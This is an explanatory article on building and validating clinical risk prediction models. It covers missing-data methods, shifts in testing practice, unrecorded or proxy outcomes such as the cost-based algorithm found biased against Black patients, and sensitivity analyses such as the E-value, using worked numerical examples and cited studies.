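The simplest method, **complete-case analysis**, drops every patient with a missing value. Digitale and colleagues describe it as the most common approach in prediction research. It can exclude many patients even when few values are missing. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) uses a breast cancer dataset in which only two of the eleven predictors were missing in more than 15% of patients, but dropping incomplete records would reduce the sample from 3,532 to 2,750.

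The remaining patients may also be unusual. In the lactate example, 15% of them die, compared with 6% of all 1,000 patients. Rusanov and colleagues found far more data on sicker patients. In their sample, 54% of patients had no medication order in the previous year and 25% had no laboratory result, so a researcher who required both would lose more than half the patients. Some patients had fuller records for reasons other than illness. Patients in the diagnostic category for pregnancy and childbirth had laboratory results on an average of 6.3 days, compared with 1.8 for patients with muscle and bone disorders. A cohort with "complete" records could therefore contain too many pregnant women.

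*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) gives the usual rule that complete-case analysis is generally justified only under MCAR. For developing a prediction model, this is stricter than necessary. The condition that matters is

P(Y | L, Z, R = 1) = P(Y | L, Z)

which means that patients with the same predictors have the same risk whether or not they were tested. The gaps may even depend on lactate itself. In simulations by Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, complete-case models lost little accuracy under such a mechanism when every later patient had complete data. They did worse when the gaps depended on the outcome, as they do whenever a doctor orders tests because of severity that nobody records.

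**Mean imputation** replaces every missing number with the average and every missing category with the most common one. This treats patients without a test as typical of those who had one. It also ignores what else is known about the patient, so an old man with kidney failure gets the same creatinine value as a healthy young woman, unless the developer uses separate averages for different groups.

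**Last value carried forward** means using a result, such as a 6 a.m. lactate, until the next one arrives. It assumes that the level hasn't changed much in the meantime. Digitale and colleagues point out that clinicians think similarly, since they repeat a test if they expect an important change. The method is less convincing in primary care, where readings may be months apart, and it gives no value for a patient who has never had the test.

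**Regression and multiple imputation.** In regression imputation, the developer fits an equation that predicts lactate from the other items and fills each gap with the predicted value. In multiple imputation, the developer instead fills each gap with a random draw from the distribution that such an equation predicts. The developer repeats this to make several completed copies of the data, fits the model to each copy, and averages the coefficients. Both methods normally assume that data are missing at random (MAR), because they learn how lactate relates to the other items from patients who have a lactate result and apply that relation to patients who do not.

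**Missing indicators, pattern sub-models and trees.** A missing indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when a value is absent. A pattern sub-model is a separate equation for each combination of available predictors. Two predictors require four equations and ten require 1,024, many of which would have very few patients. Some tree-based programs accept missing values directly. When one of these trees splits patients by lactate, it sends those without a result down whichever branch reduces the training error most.

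These approaches use the absence of a lactate test as information, so they don't have to recover the missing level, and MNAR is not in itself a problem for them. But they assume that an absent test means the same thing in use as it did in training. Sisk and colleagues note that this is doubtful in routine care, because the tendency to take a measurement varies between providers and over time.

### Why prediction needs different advice

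Much of the standard advice on missing data comes from research that estimates effects. A researcher who wants to know how strongly lactate is related to death needs the coefficient she would have found if everyone had been tested, with a realistic margin of error. Multiple imputation is popular because it can provide both when its assumptions hold. A prediction model instead needs to estimate the next patient's risk accurately from whatever is on record. An unbiased coefficient is useful for this only if it improves the prediction, and the pattern of missing values, which complicates the estimation of effects, may improve it too.

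The two purposes require different choices about whether to use the outcome when filling in missing values. Mi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that multiple imputation must include the outcome to give unbiased results, while regression imputation must leave it out.

The lactate records show why multiple imputation needs to include the outcome. Suppose the MAR explanation is true, so 198 of the 700 untested patients have high lactate. The death rates among all 1,000 patients are then 13.1% with high lactate and 3.0% with normal lactate. Imputation that includes the outcome recovers these figures. If the analyst ignores deaths and assigns high lactate to a third of the untested patients, the same proportion as among tested patients, the estimated rates are 10.4% and 3.8%. Assigning values without regard to who died makes the link between lactate and death look weaker than it is.

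Regression imputation replaces each missing value with a single predicted value, without adding random variation. If the regression uses death as a predictor, an imputed lactate level partly encodes whether the patient died, and the prediction model will give lactate too much weight.

Sisk and colleagues compared these choices in simulated datasets of 10,000 patients with two predictors, one of which had missing values. They varied the missingness mechanism, the amount of missing data and the strength of the predictors. When hospitals would also have to impute missing values at the bedside, leaving the outcome out of the imputation throughout produced better-calibrated models. This was true even for multiple imputation, although leaving it out biased the coefficients. The differences in overall accuracy were small.

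Multiple imputation is also awkward to run in a clinic. The standard procedure, as Mi and colleagues describe it, is to add the new patient to the development data, repeat the imputations and refit the models. The hospital would need a secure copy of the original patients' data and enough computing time, whereas regression imputation needs only the stored equations.

### Matching the method across development, validation and use

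Tsvetanova and colleagues asked which combinations of methods give an accurate estimate of how a model will perform in use. They simulated 600 scenarios, with 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for validation. Each model had two predictors, one of them missing in 10%, 20% or 50% of patients, and the mechanism behind the missing data could differ between development and validation. Every patient had a recorded outcome, which isn't always true in hospitals.

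The right way to handle missing data depends on whether the finished model will accept missing values. If clinicians must enter every predictor, the developer should use complete data, or multiple imputation that includes the outcome, for both development and validation. This worked well when data were missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR), and when missingness depended on the outcome. But when missingness depended on the missing value itself, no imputation method applied to the validation data gave an unbiased estimate of the model's performance with complete data.

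If a model will be used on patients with missing data, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend handling the missing values the same way in development, validation and practice. They suggest regression imputation or pattern sub-models, because a hospital can apply either to a single new patient. A common alternative is to validate with multiple imputation and then fill in averages in the clinic. This gives a misleading estimate of performance, because multiple imputation approximates how the model would perform with complete data, which the clinic doesn't have.

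QRISK3 has a similar mismatch. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits patients with complete data, but the calculator fills gaps with averages. Ideally, Tsvetanova and colleagues say, there would be one model for complete records and another for incomplete ones.

The error in the estimated performance depended mostly on how researchers filled in missing values during validation, and much less on how the original developers had filled in theirs. A hospital that buys a model can therefore get a fair estimate of the model's performance by handling missing values in its test data exactly as its live system will, even if it doesn't know what the developers did. The model may still perform worse than one built for that method.

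The comparison was repeated on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, of whom 204 (3.1%) died within 90 days. A measure of how well the lungs transfer gas was missing for 1,208 patients, and four other predictors were missing for fewer. Multiple and regression imputation gave similar estimates and could be used interchangeably. For a system that would use either method in practice, validating with complete cases, pattern sub-models or averages in place of missing values gave quite different results.

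This is weaker evidence than the simulation. The registry had already removed variables with more than 20% missing, and nobody knew the true missing values, so the researchers couldn't test what happens when complete data are required. The recommendation to match methods is also partly circular. Tsvetanova and colleagues measured bias against the result obtained when gaps in the validation data were filled as they would be in practice, so a method that matches practice has zero bias by definition, and only the size of the other methods' bias is informative. These results all assume that the gaps in the validation data resemble those in later use.

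### Does the mechanism matter less than the amount?

Digitale and colleagues tested the methods on much richer data. They used records of 886 children and 1,220 periods on a breathing tube, with 99 variables such as vital signs, ventilator settings and laboratory results. The main task was to predict whether a child would be successfully off the tube 12 hours later, and the second was to predict blood pressure four hours ahead.

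In the original data, 18% of values were missing. The researchers filled these in to create a complete dataset, then deleted values under MCAR, MAR and three strengths of MNAR, each with about half, the same or double the original amount missing. They repeated each of these 15 combinations 20 times, which gave 300 datasets per outcome. They trained models on the earlier 75% of the breathing-tube periods and tested them on the later 25%.

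Carrying the last value forward reproduced the deleted values most closely, followed by imputation with random forests, which average many decision trees. Carrying the last value forward also generally led to the best predictions, but its advantage over other imputation methods averaged only 1.3%. For ranking children by their chance of coming off the breathing tube, multiple imputation with random forests had a higher AUROC until the amount of missing data doubled. Tree models that could handle missing values directly did reasonably well without imputation. Performance depended more on how much data was missing than on why it was missing.

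Carrying the last value forward may have done well partly because of how the researchers built the complete dataset. They filled many of the original gaps by drawing a straight line between the readings before and after, which makes values change smoothly. But the method still did well when they looked separately at values that had actually been measured. It worked best for variables that change slowly, so the result is believable for intensive care.

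The finding about the mechanism is easier to misread because Digitale and colleagues deleted values from the whole dataset before dividing it by date. The same rule therefore produced the gaps in the training and test data, and a model that learned to use the pattern of gaps would find the same pattern in the test. This means the experiment can't show how a method performs after doctors change their testing habits. It also can't show how unusual the children's unmeasured values were, because the researchers had to estimate them. A hospital can conclude that the mechanism may matter little while it stays the same, at least where staff take measurements often.

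A newer comparison has the same limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*, tested eight imputation methods on intensive care, breast cancer and COVID-19 data, with 10% to 90% of values missing. They applied the same type of missingness mechanism to training and test data, and acknowledge that their version of MNAR may not resemble real test ordering. Two established methods, one based on regression equations and one on random forests, reconstructed the missing values most accurately, but this didn't reliably improve predictions. Across all conditions, neither method's AUROC differed significantly from that of filling in the median. Adding indicators for missing values to median imputation helped a little in some settings and not in others.

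Ehrig and colleagues found no benefit or harm from missingness indicators in simulated records of 250 older adults with five visits each. Li and colleagues cite a review in which 63% of 46 imputation studies on health records simulated data missing completely at random, the least realistic mechanism. So most of this research is more informative about random gaps than about gaps caused by doctors' decisions.

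### What happens when testing changes

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the hospital's model could treat "not measured" as its own category. It would then predict a 2% risk of death for patients without a lactate test, 8% for those with normal lactate and 30% for those with high lactate. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.79.

The hospital then introduces a protocol that requires a lactate test for everyone. The next 1,000 patients are just like the previous ones, and the 700 whom doctors would not have tested prove to have normal lactate. Treatment doesn't change, so 60 patients die, as before. But the model now sees 900 patients with normal lactate and 100 with high lactate, and it predicts

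900 × 8% + 100 × 30% = 72 + 30 = 102 deaths.

The predicted total is 70% too high, although nobody's health has changed. Patients with a normal result used to be ones whose doctors suspected something was wrong, but under the protocol doctors were worried about only 200 of the 900. The true risk with normal lactate is now 30 in 900, or 3.3%. The AUROC also falls, to 0.71, because the model can no longer distinguish those 200 patients from the 700 at low risk.

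Adjusting only the calibration intercept would bring the total back to 60, but it would lower the predicted risk for patients with high lactate from 30% to 19%, even though 30% was correct for them.

Other ways of handling the 700 patients in the training data would have given different results:

| Treatment of the 700 in training | Risk if normal | Risk if high | Deaths predicted under the protocol |
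|---|---|---|---|
| Separate "not measured" group | 8% | 30% | 102 |
| Left out (complete cases) | 8% | 30% | 102 |
| Filled in as normal | 3.3% | 30% | 60 |
| Multiple imputation with the outcome | 3.0% | 13.1% | 40 |

Filling in "normal" gives the right answer because its assumption happened to be true. If 198 of the 700 had turned out to have high lactate, multiple imputation would have been correct, and the model that filled in "normal" would have predicted 113 deaths. No one could tell from the records from before the protocol which model is right. When doctors still chose whom to test, filling in "normal" would have given an AUROC of only 0.71, because it discards the information in their choice.

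Sisk and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations. When missingness depended on the outcome, adding an indicator for missing values improved predictions as long as later patients also had missing values, and models with the indicator could even outperform models with complete data. But if every later patient had complete data, the indicator made calibration worse. Predictions were then too low on average, because simulated patients with the outcome were more likely to lack the value.

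*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines missingness shift as a difference in the missing-data mechanism between two settings that have the same joint distribution of true features and outcomes, P(X, Y). The new lactate protocol fits this definition.

They prove that the shift is relatively harmless under two conditions. The model's inputs must show which values are missing, and the gaps must be either random or dependent only on items that are always recorded. Patients with the same recorded values and the same gaps then have the same risk in both settings, which is called covariate shift. A sufficiently flexible model stays correct if its training data included the patterns of gaps that occur later. In the lactate example, the inputs show which values are missing, but the second condition fails because doctors chose whom to test partly by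 unrecorded severity, and the risk for patients with a normal result drops from 8% to 3.3%.

The shift is harder to handle when the record doesn't distinguish "no" from "not recorded". Zhou and colleagues worked with a health provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to official figures, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many patients had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a mass vaccination site. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly, and a model trained on the old records would receive very different inputs.

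These errors can make a model worse than no model at all. Suppose an outcome is Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₂ = −3X₁ + noise, and X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. A model with the correct weights has an average squared error of 1. At a second hospital nobody records X₁, so the software reads it as 0. The error rises to 10, while predicting the average outcome for every patient would give an error of only 2. With X₁ set to 0, the model's prediction is just X₂, and the 3X₁ term no longer cancels the −3X₁ contained in X₂.

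Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction for this situation. If the share of patients marked as vaccinated rises from 40% to 80% and actual vaccination has not changed, the recording rate must have doubled, even if neither the old nor the new rate is known. For linear models, such ratios are enough to calculate the best weights for the new setting without new outcome data. But the method assumes that records are missing purely by chance, which is doubtful for vaccination if patients who often visit the hospital are both sicker and more likely to have their doses recorded there.

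The hospital could try to preserve the old signal by recording whether a doctor requested each lactate test or the protocol triggered it. The original risks of 2%, 8% and 30% would still apply if doctors kept making the same requests. But doctors have little reason to request a test that every patient gets automatically.

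## What if the outcome is unrecorded or badly defined?

The new lactate protocol changed a predictor, but the hospital still knew which patients had died. Many other outcomes are less certain. A missing lactate result leaves an empty field, whereas a missing diagnosis or readmission usually appears in the training file as a "no", and nothing distinguishes it from a true "no". This can happen in several ways:

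- The patient goes elsewhere. A man leaves one hospital and a week later returns to another, so the first hospital has no record of a readmission.
- Nobody tests the patient. A woman has heart disease, but no doctor orders the scan that would confirm it.
- Follow-up ends early. A developer wants to predict death within a year, but some patients entered the records only six months ago.
- A proxy stands in for the outcome. A developer wants to predict who needs care, but the data show only what care people received or what it cost.

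### Groups that doctors test less

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with the same disease. Doctors test 80 of those 100 in group A but only 40 in group B. The test is always right, and the model's developer labels everyone without a test as healthy.

| Patients with the disease | Tested, labelled ill | Not tested, labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 |
| Group B | 40 | 60 |

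The true rate is 10% in both groups, but the labels give 8% for group A and 4% for group B. A model that can tell the groups apart, even indirectly through postcode, will learn those lower rates. If the hospital then tests only patients with a predicted risk of at least 5%, nobody in group B gets a test. The next version of the model then has even fewer diagnoses from group B to learn from.

Validating the model on new patients from the same hospital does not reveal the problem, because the rates in the labels are again 8% and 4%. These match the model's predictions, so it looks perfectly calibrated. A correct model that predicts 10% for everyone would seem to overestimate the cases in group B by 150%.

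Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call the difference in testing rates "disparate censorship". They define "undertesting" as testing one group less than another at the same level of risk. Undertesting does not always make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other. In their simulations, the gap in AUROC between two groups grew when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, but stayed at 0.01 or less when they undertested the lower-risk group. These results don't address calibration.

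Real differences in testing can be much smaller than those in the table. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White patients at two American emergency departments, matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. White patients were more likely to have a blood count, by 1.7 percentage points at the first hospital and 2.0 at the second, and a blood culture, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. At the first hospital, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, a relative difference of about 8%. Black patients, however, were about two points more likely to have a troponin test. The study can't show which group's testing rate was closer to the right one.

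### Training only on tested patients

A developer could instead leave untested patients out, but the model may then learn the reverse of the true pattern. Suppose 2,000 people come to an emergency department with possible heart disease, and half have an abnormal ECG. Of the 1,000 with an abnormal ECG, 300 have the disease, and doctors test 500 chosen at random. Of the 1,000 with a normal ECG, only 50 have the disease. Doctors test 90 people from this group because of worrying symptoms, and 45 of those tested have the disease.

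| | Ill, among tested | Ill, among untested |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ECG | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Normal ECG | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 910 (0.5%) |

A model that sees only the ECGs of tested patients learns that a normal one is more dangerous.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in real data. They further trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUROCs were 0.740 to 0.770. Patients who were not catheterised had no such label, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted death or another major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUROCs for these patients were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected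 from guessing.

The change of outcome could explain part of that drop, since some cardiac events are unrelated to a missed blockage. But a second experiment supports the researchers' explanation. They trained separate models on patients in Chongqing, all of whom had undergone angiography, and tested them on the American patients. Models for the types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310.

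### Readmissions to other hospitals

Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, a dissertation at Duke University, defines observability as the probability that an outcome is on record, given that it occurred. Since a "no" is wrong only for patients who had the outcome, the gaps are missing not at random. Yan estimated the observability of 30-day readmission among Medicare patients with end-stage kidney disease:

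1. Duke's own records covered 5,564 hospital stays, and 25.1% of them had a recorded readmission.
2. Medicare claims, which should include readmissions to any hospital, covered 53,009 similar stays in North Carolina. The readmission rate was 30.5%.
3. Yan weighted the claims patients to resemble Duke's in age, sex, race, length of stay and diagnoses. Their readmission rate became 27.4%.
4. Dividing 25.1% by 27.4% gives an observability of 91.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 98%.

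The estimate was 98% for men and 84% for women. It was 93% for Black patients, 80% for White patients and 57% for Hispanic patients. The estimate for Hispanic patients comes from only 93 stays and has an interval of 31% to 84%.

This method doesn't require linking individual patients across databases, but it assumes that Duke's patients would have had the same readmission rate as the weighted claims patients. If Duke is better than other hospitals at preventing readmissions, the method counts the prevented ones as unrecorded. This is a real possibility because Duke uses a readmission model to direct extra follow-up to high-risk patients. The two datasets also cover different periods, 2014 to 2018 for the claims and 2015 to 2022 for the Duke records.

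Yan's simulations show how unrecorded outcomes can mislead a developer choosing predictors. Suppose patients who live far away are as likely as others to be readmitted, but more often to another hospital, where the readmission goes unrecorded. A model without distance as a predictor underestimates everyone's risk to a similar degree. Adding distance makes the model underestimate risk mainly for those who live far away, but it appears to help when judged by the recorded outcomes. In one simulation, the apparent difference in calibration between the two groups shrank from 0.37 to almost zero, while the difference in AUROC did not change. The developer has to use knowledge of the hospital to decide whether distance affects readmission or only whether it is recorded.

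### When follow-up ends early

Suppose a model predicts death within a year, and 100 of 1,000 patients die in the first six months. Of the 900 survivors, 450 entered the records too recently to have any more follow-up. Of the other 450, 45 die in the next six months. Counting everyone without a recorded death as a survivor gives a risk of 145 in 1,000, or 14.5%. The Kaplan–Meier method instead multiplies the survival rates of the two periods:

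1 − (900/1,000) × (405/450) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Inverse probability of censoring weights give the same answer. Only half of the survivors were followed further, so each of the 45 later deaths counts twice, which gives a total of 100 + 90 = 190 deaths in 1,000. For outcomes with a time limit, *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) recommends estimating the observed risk with the Kaplan–Meier method, or with the related Aalen–Johansen method if another event can prevent the outcome, as death prevents readmission.

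Both calculations in the example assume that the 450 patients without further follow-up would have died at the same rate as the others. This is reasonable if those patients arrived later, but much less reasonable if patients leave the records because they move to a hospice.

A developer could also train on earlier patients with complete follow-up, but care may have changed since then. Yan combined earlier and recent patients, using a neural network that learns features on which the two groups look alike. The method treats recent patients with a recorded outcome as known cases and the rest as undecided. It predicted one-year mortality after COVID-19 and neurodevelopmental conditions in children better than the comparison models did, and usually came close to a model trained on complete outcomes.

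### Cost as a proxy for need

The best-known case of a bad proxy is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as specially trained nurses and additional primary care visits. Its designers used past patients' health spending to represent medical need, a common benchmark according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Less money was spent on Black patients because access to care was unequal. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

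An earlier evaluation missed this because it compared the algorithm's predictions with costs, which were the wrong outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the algorithm predicted costs well and so looked well calibrated across racial groups.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the 2019 finding concerned one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. Later research has looked for ways to catch such errors before a model is used. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool that compares candidate outcomes, in this case total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. It needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available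 data, to identify the least biased outcome, but it can choose only among recorded outcomes.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Even a recorded outcome can depend on which definition is used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model silently on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They had trained it locally on Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research. They then tested the same scores against Sepsis-3, SEP-1 (the basis of American hospital quality reports) and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE, which public health agencies use for surveillance).

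| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2,366 | 5,832 | 3,881 |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, admitted from emergency department | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| AUPRC | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. The model has its highest AUROC on SEP-1 but its highest AUPRC on Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. A hospital therefore can't compare two sepsis models by their published AUROCs unless the studies used the same definition of sepsis.

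The choice of patients matters even more here. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Much of the model's high AUROC comes from separating these patients from those ill enough to be admitted. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, the model flagged 21% of encounters and detected 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

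Dutta and colleagues also repeated the Sepsis-3 test using only scores from before a clinician acted. A cut-off at the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference. A cut-off at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75 but raised the AUPRC to 0.38. The higher AUPRC suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients who remained in the analysis, so the lower AUROC may partly reflect a different mix of patients.

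### One cancer or several?

A definition also has to specify who counts as not having the outcome. In a model of pancreatic cancer, that group normally includes healthy people and people with any other disease. *Mitigation of outcome conflation in predicting patient outcomes using electronic health records* (Reincke and Aghaeepour, 2025) tested an existing model that predicts pancreatic cancer from a patient's sequence of diagnosis codes. In 2.3 million new patients, the model's scores predicted pancreatic cancer but also correlated with ovarian cancer.

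Reincke and Aghaeepour attribute this to underlying confounders, and a simulation showed that confounders can make a single-outcome model less specific. Giving a woman with ovarian cancer a high score for pancreatic cancer hardly lowers the model's overall accuracy, because such women are a tiny share of the people without pancreatic cancer. But the high score could lead her doctors to examine the wrong organ.

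One remedy is a model that predicts several types of cancer at once, so it has to learn what distinguishes them. This model was more specific than the single-outcome model and performed no worse. It still can't distinguish pancreatic cancer from a disease that the developers didn't include among the outcomes.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for this kind of confusion. The analyst names an outcome that the model should not be predicting, recalibrates the scores separately for that outcome and for each acceptable version of the intended one, and compares the average errors. The model passes only if its error is convincingly lower for every version of the intended outcome than for the unwanted one. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small, and a pass doesn't show that the intended outcome was a good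 choice.

### How to recover missing outcomes

Reviewers can read the charts of a random sample of patients labelled healthy. In group B of the first example, 960 patients have that label. If reviewers find 12 missed cases in 200 charts, they can estimate about 58 among the 960, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 100. The estimate assumes the charts contain enough evidence to recognise the disease. This method works well for a diagnosis that a doctor described in a note but never coded, and badly for a disease that nobody looked for.

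Linking the records to insurance claims or death registers can recover events that happened elsewhere. *Validation of an all-source composite mortality endpoint in the US population* compared the National Death Index with a death indicator for cancer patients that the company ConcertAI built from several sources. The indicator identified 95.0% of deaths, and claims data accounted for 5.2 percentage points of that. Its specificity was 96.5%, so it also marked some living patients as dead. Linkage can't identify a disease that no hospital diagnosed, and it relies on matching the right people and on the linked source covering them throughout follow-up.

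Inverse probability weighting works here too, with tested patients standing in for similar untested ones. If D is 1 for tested patients and 0 for others, π(X) is the probability of a test given the recorded features, and L is the model's error on a patient, then

estimated error = average of (D / π(X)) × L

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends this to a new hospital by also multiplying by p_T(X) / p_S(X), which is how common patients with features X are at the new hospital relative to the old one. The full method adds a correction based on predicted errors. In experiments with intensive care records, it estimated a model's error at the new site more accurately than methods that handled only one of the two problems.

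As with treatments, the weights require exchangeability (tested and untested patients with the same recorded features have the same risk) and positivity (every kind of patient has some chance of being tested). For a new hospital, the relation between features and outcome must also be the same there. Ulichney and Coston point out that the data can't directly confirm this.

In the ECG example, exchangeability fails if nobody records symptoms. Each tested patient with a normal ECG then has a weight of 1,000/90, or about 11. After weighting, an estimated 50% of all patients with a normal ECG are ill, but the true figure is 5%. Recording the symptoms would not be enough, because positivity would still fail if doctors tested nobody who had a normal ECG and no symptoms, as happened here.

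Testing a random subset of the untested patients avoids both problems. A random tenth would include 50 people with an abnormal ECG, about 15 of them ill, and 91 with a normal ECG, of whom probably at most one would be ill. That is enough to show that the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order, although estimating the risk after a normal ECG precisely would take many more tests. Refusals could still bias the result, since patients who refuse the test may differ from those who accept. A hospital can do this with a blood test or an ultrasound scan, but could hardly justify catheterising people at random. For an invasive test, researchers may have to rely on later events, as Schubert and colleagues did.

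## How strong would an unmeasured confounder have to be to overturn a result?

A hospital can run an extra test on a random sample of patients, but it can rarely withhold a treatment at random. Researchers who estimate a treatment's effect from records can instead use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change their conclusion.

These methods are designed for estimated treatment effects, so they suit treatment recommenders and what-if predictions but do not apply directly to risk scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients whose severity was not recorded, the forecast of 165 deaths was correct, and it contained no treatment effect for a confounder to distort. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) recommends the E-value, the best-known measure, for studies of cause and effect and explicitly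 excludes predictive and prognostic modelling.

The same 1,000 patients are a good test of the methods because we know that the treatment halves every patient's risk of death, so the true risk ratio is 0.5. But 17% of treated patients and 16% of untreated patients die, which gives an observed ratio of 1.06.

### From Cornfield's condition to the E-value

The oldest of these arguments comes from the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and sceptics suggested that some unknown factor led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that, to explain the difference in risk, such a factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and that nobody had found one (recounted in Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026, *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis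 in causal inference*).

To see why, suppose that the exposure has no effect. People with the factor have a risk of r₁ and people without it have a lower risk, r₀. The factor is present in a share p₁ of exposed people and a share p₀ of unexposed people. The observed risk ratio is then

RR = (r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)) / (r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀))

Without the leading r₀ in the numerator and denominator, the ratio would be exactly p₁/p₀. Adding the same positive amount to both pulls the ratio towards 1, so p₁/p₀ must be at least RR, which is Cornfield's condition. Schlesselman later added that r₁/r₀ must also be at least RR, since neither group's risk can be above r₁ or below r₀.

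Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined the two ratios into a stricter limit. RR₁ measures how unevenly the confounder is spread: it is the largest ratio, over all levels of the confounder, between that level's share in one treatment group and its share in the other. RR₂ measures how much the confounder matters for the outcome: it is the ratio of the highest to the lowest risk across its levels, within whichever treatment group makes that ratio larger. Confounding can then change the observed risk ratio by at most the bounding factor

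B = RR₁ × RR₂ / (RR₁ + RR₂ − 1)

The limit holds for a confounder with any number of levels, and for several confounders taken together. If one ratio grows indefinitely, B approaches the other ratio, which gives the older conditions.

Among the 1,000 patients, 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated were severely ill, so RR₁ is 4. Without treatment, 40% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones die, so RR₂ is also 4. The bounding factor is 16/7, or 2.29. Dividing and multiplying the observed risk ratio of 1.06 by 2.29 gives a range of 0.46 to 2.43 for the true ratio. This range includes the true value of 0.5, but it also includes 2, which would mean that the treatment doubles mortality.

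Researchers usually don't know RR₁ and RR₂. The E-value avoids the guess by setting both to the same number, g, and asking how large g must be to explain the whole association. B becomes g²/(2g − 1), and setting this equal to the observed ratio and solving for g gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value is 3.41 for a risk ratio of 2 and 17.5 for smokers' ninefold risk of cancer. A confounder that was only nine times as common among smokers would therefore also need an enormous effect on cancer to explain the ninefold risk. For a ratio below 1, the researcher takes the inverse before calculating the E-value.

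VanderWeele and Ding illustrate the E-value with research on breastfeeding. In one study, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as those fed only breast milk, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 8.7. The E-value is 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the end of the interval nearest to 1. Breastfeeding had a risk ratio of 0.80 for childhood leukaemia, with corresponding E-values of 1.8 and 1.4. The leukaemia result was highly significant (p < 0.001), but VanderWeele and Ding consider it much weaker evidence of causation, since a modest confounder could explain it. However small a larger sample makes the p-value, the strength of the association still limits the E-value.

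The observed ratio of 1.06 among the 1,000 patients has an E-value of only 1.32. A reader would rightly conclude that the apparent harm is fragile, but might not suspect that confounding is hiding a large benefit. The same method can be used to calculate how strong a confounder must be to move the ratio to a value other than 1. Moving it from 1.06 to 0.5 requires both confounder ratios to be about 3.67, and severity exceeds this, with both ratios equal to 4.

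### Limits on how treatment is chosen

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes that Cornfield-type analyses work best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios. Two other approaches assume a limit on the confounder's influence on treatment but not on its effect on the outcome.

Rosenbaum's Γ is the largest ratio allowed between the odds of treatment of two patients with the same recorded features. It suits studies that match each treated patient to a similar untreated one. Suppose that exactly one patient died in each of 100 such pairs, and that the untreated patient died in 70 of them. If the treatment does nothing and there is no hidden confounding, each patient in a pair is equally likely to be the one who died, and a split of 70 or more is very improbable. With Γ = 1.5, confounding could raise the chance that the untreated patient is the one who died to 1.5/2.5, or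 60%. A split this uneven would then occur about 2.5% of the time, so confounding of that strength is unlikely to explain the result. With Γ = 2, the chance could rise to 67% and the split would occur more than a quarter of the time, so confounding could plausibly explain the result even if the treatment does nothing.

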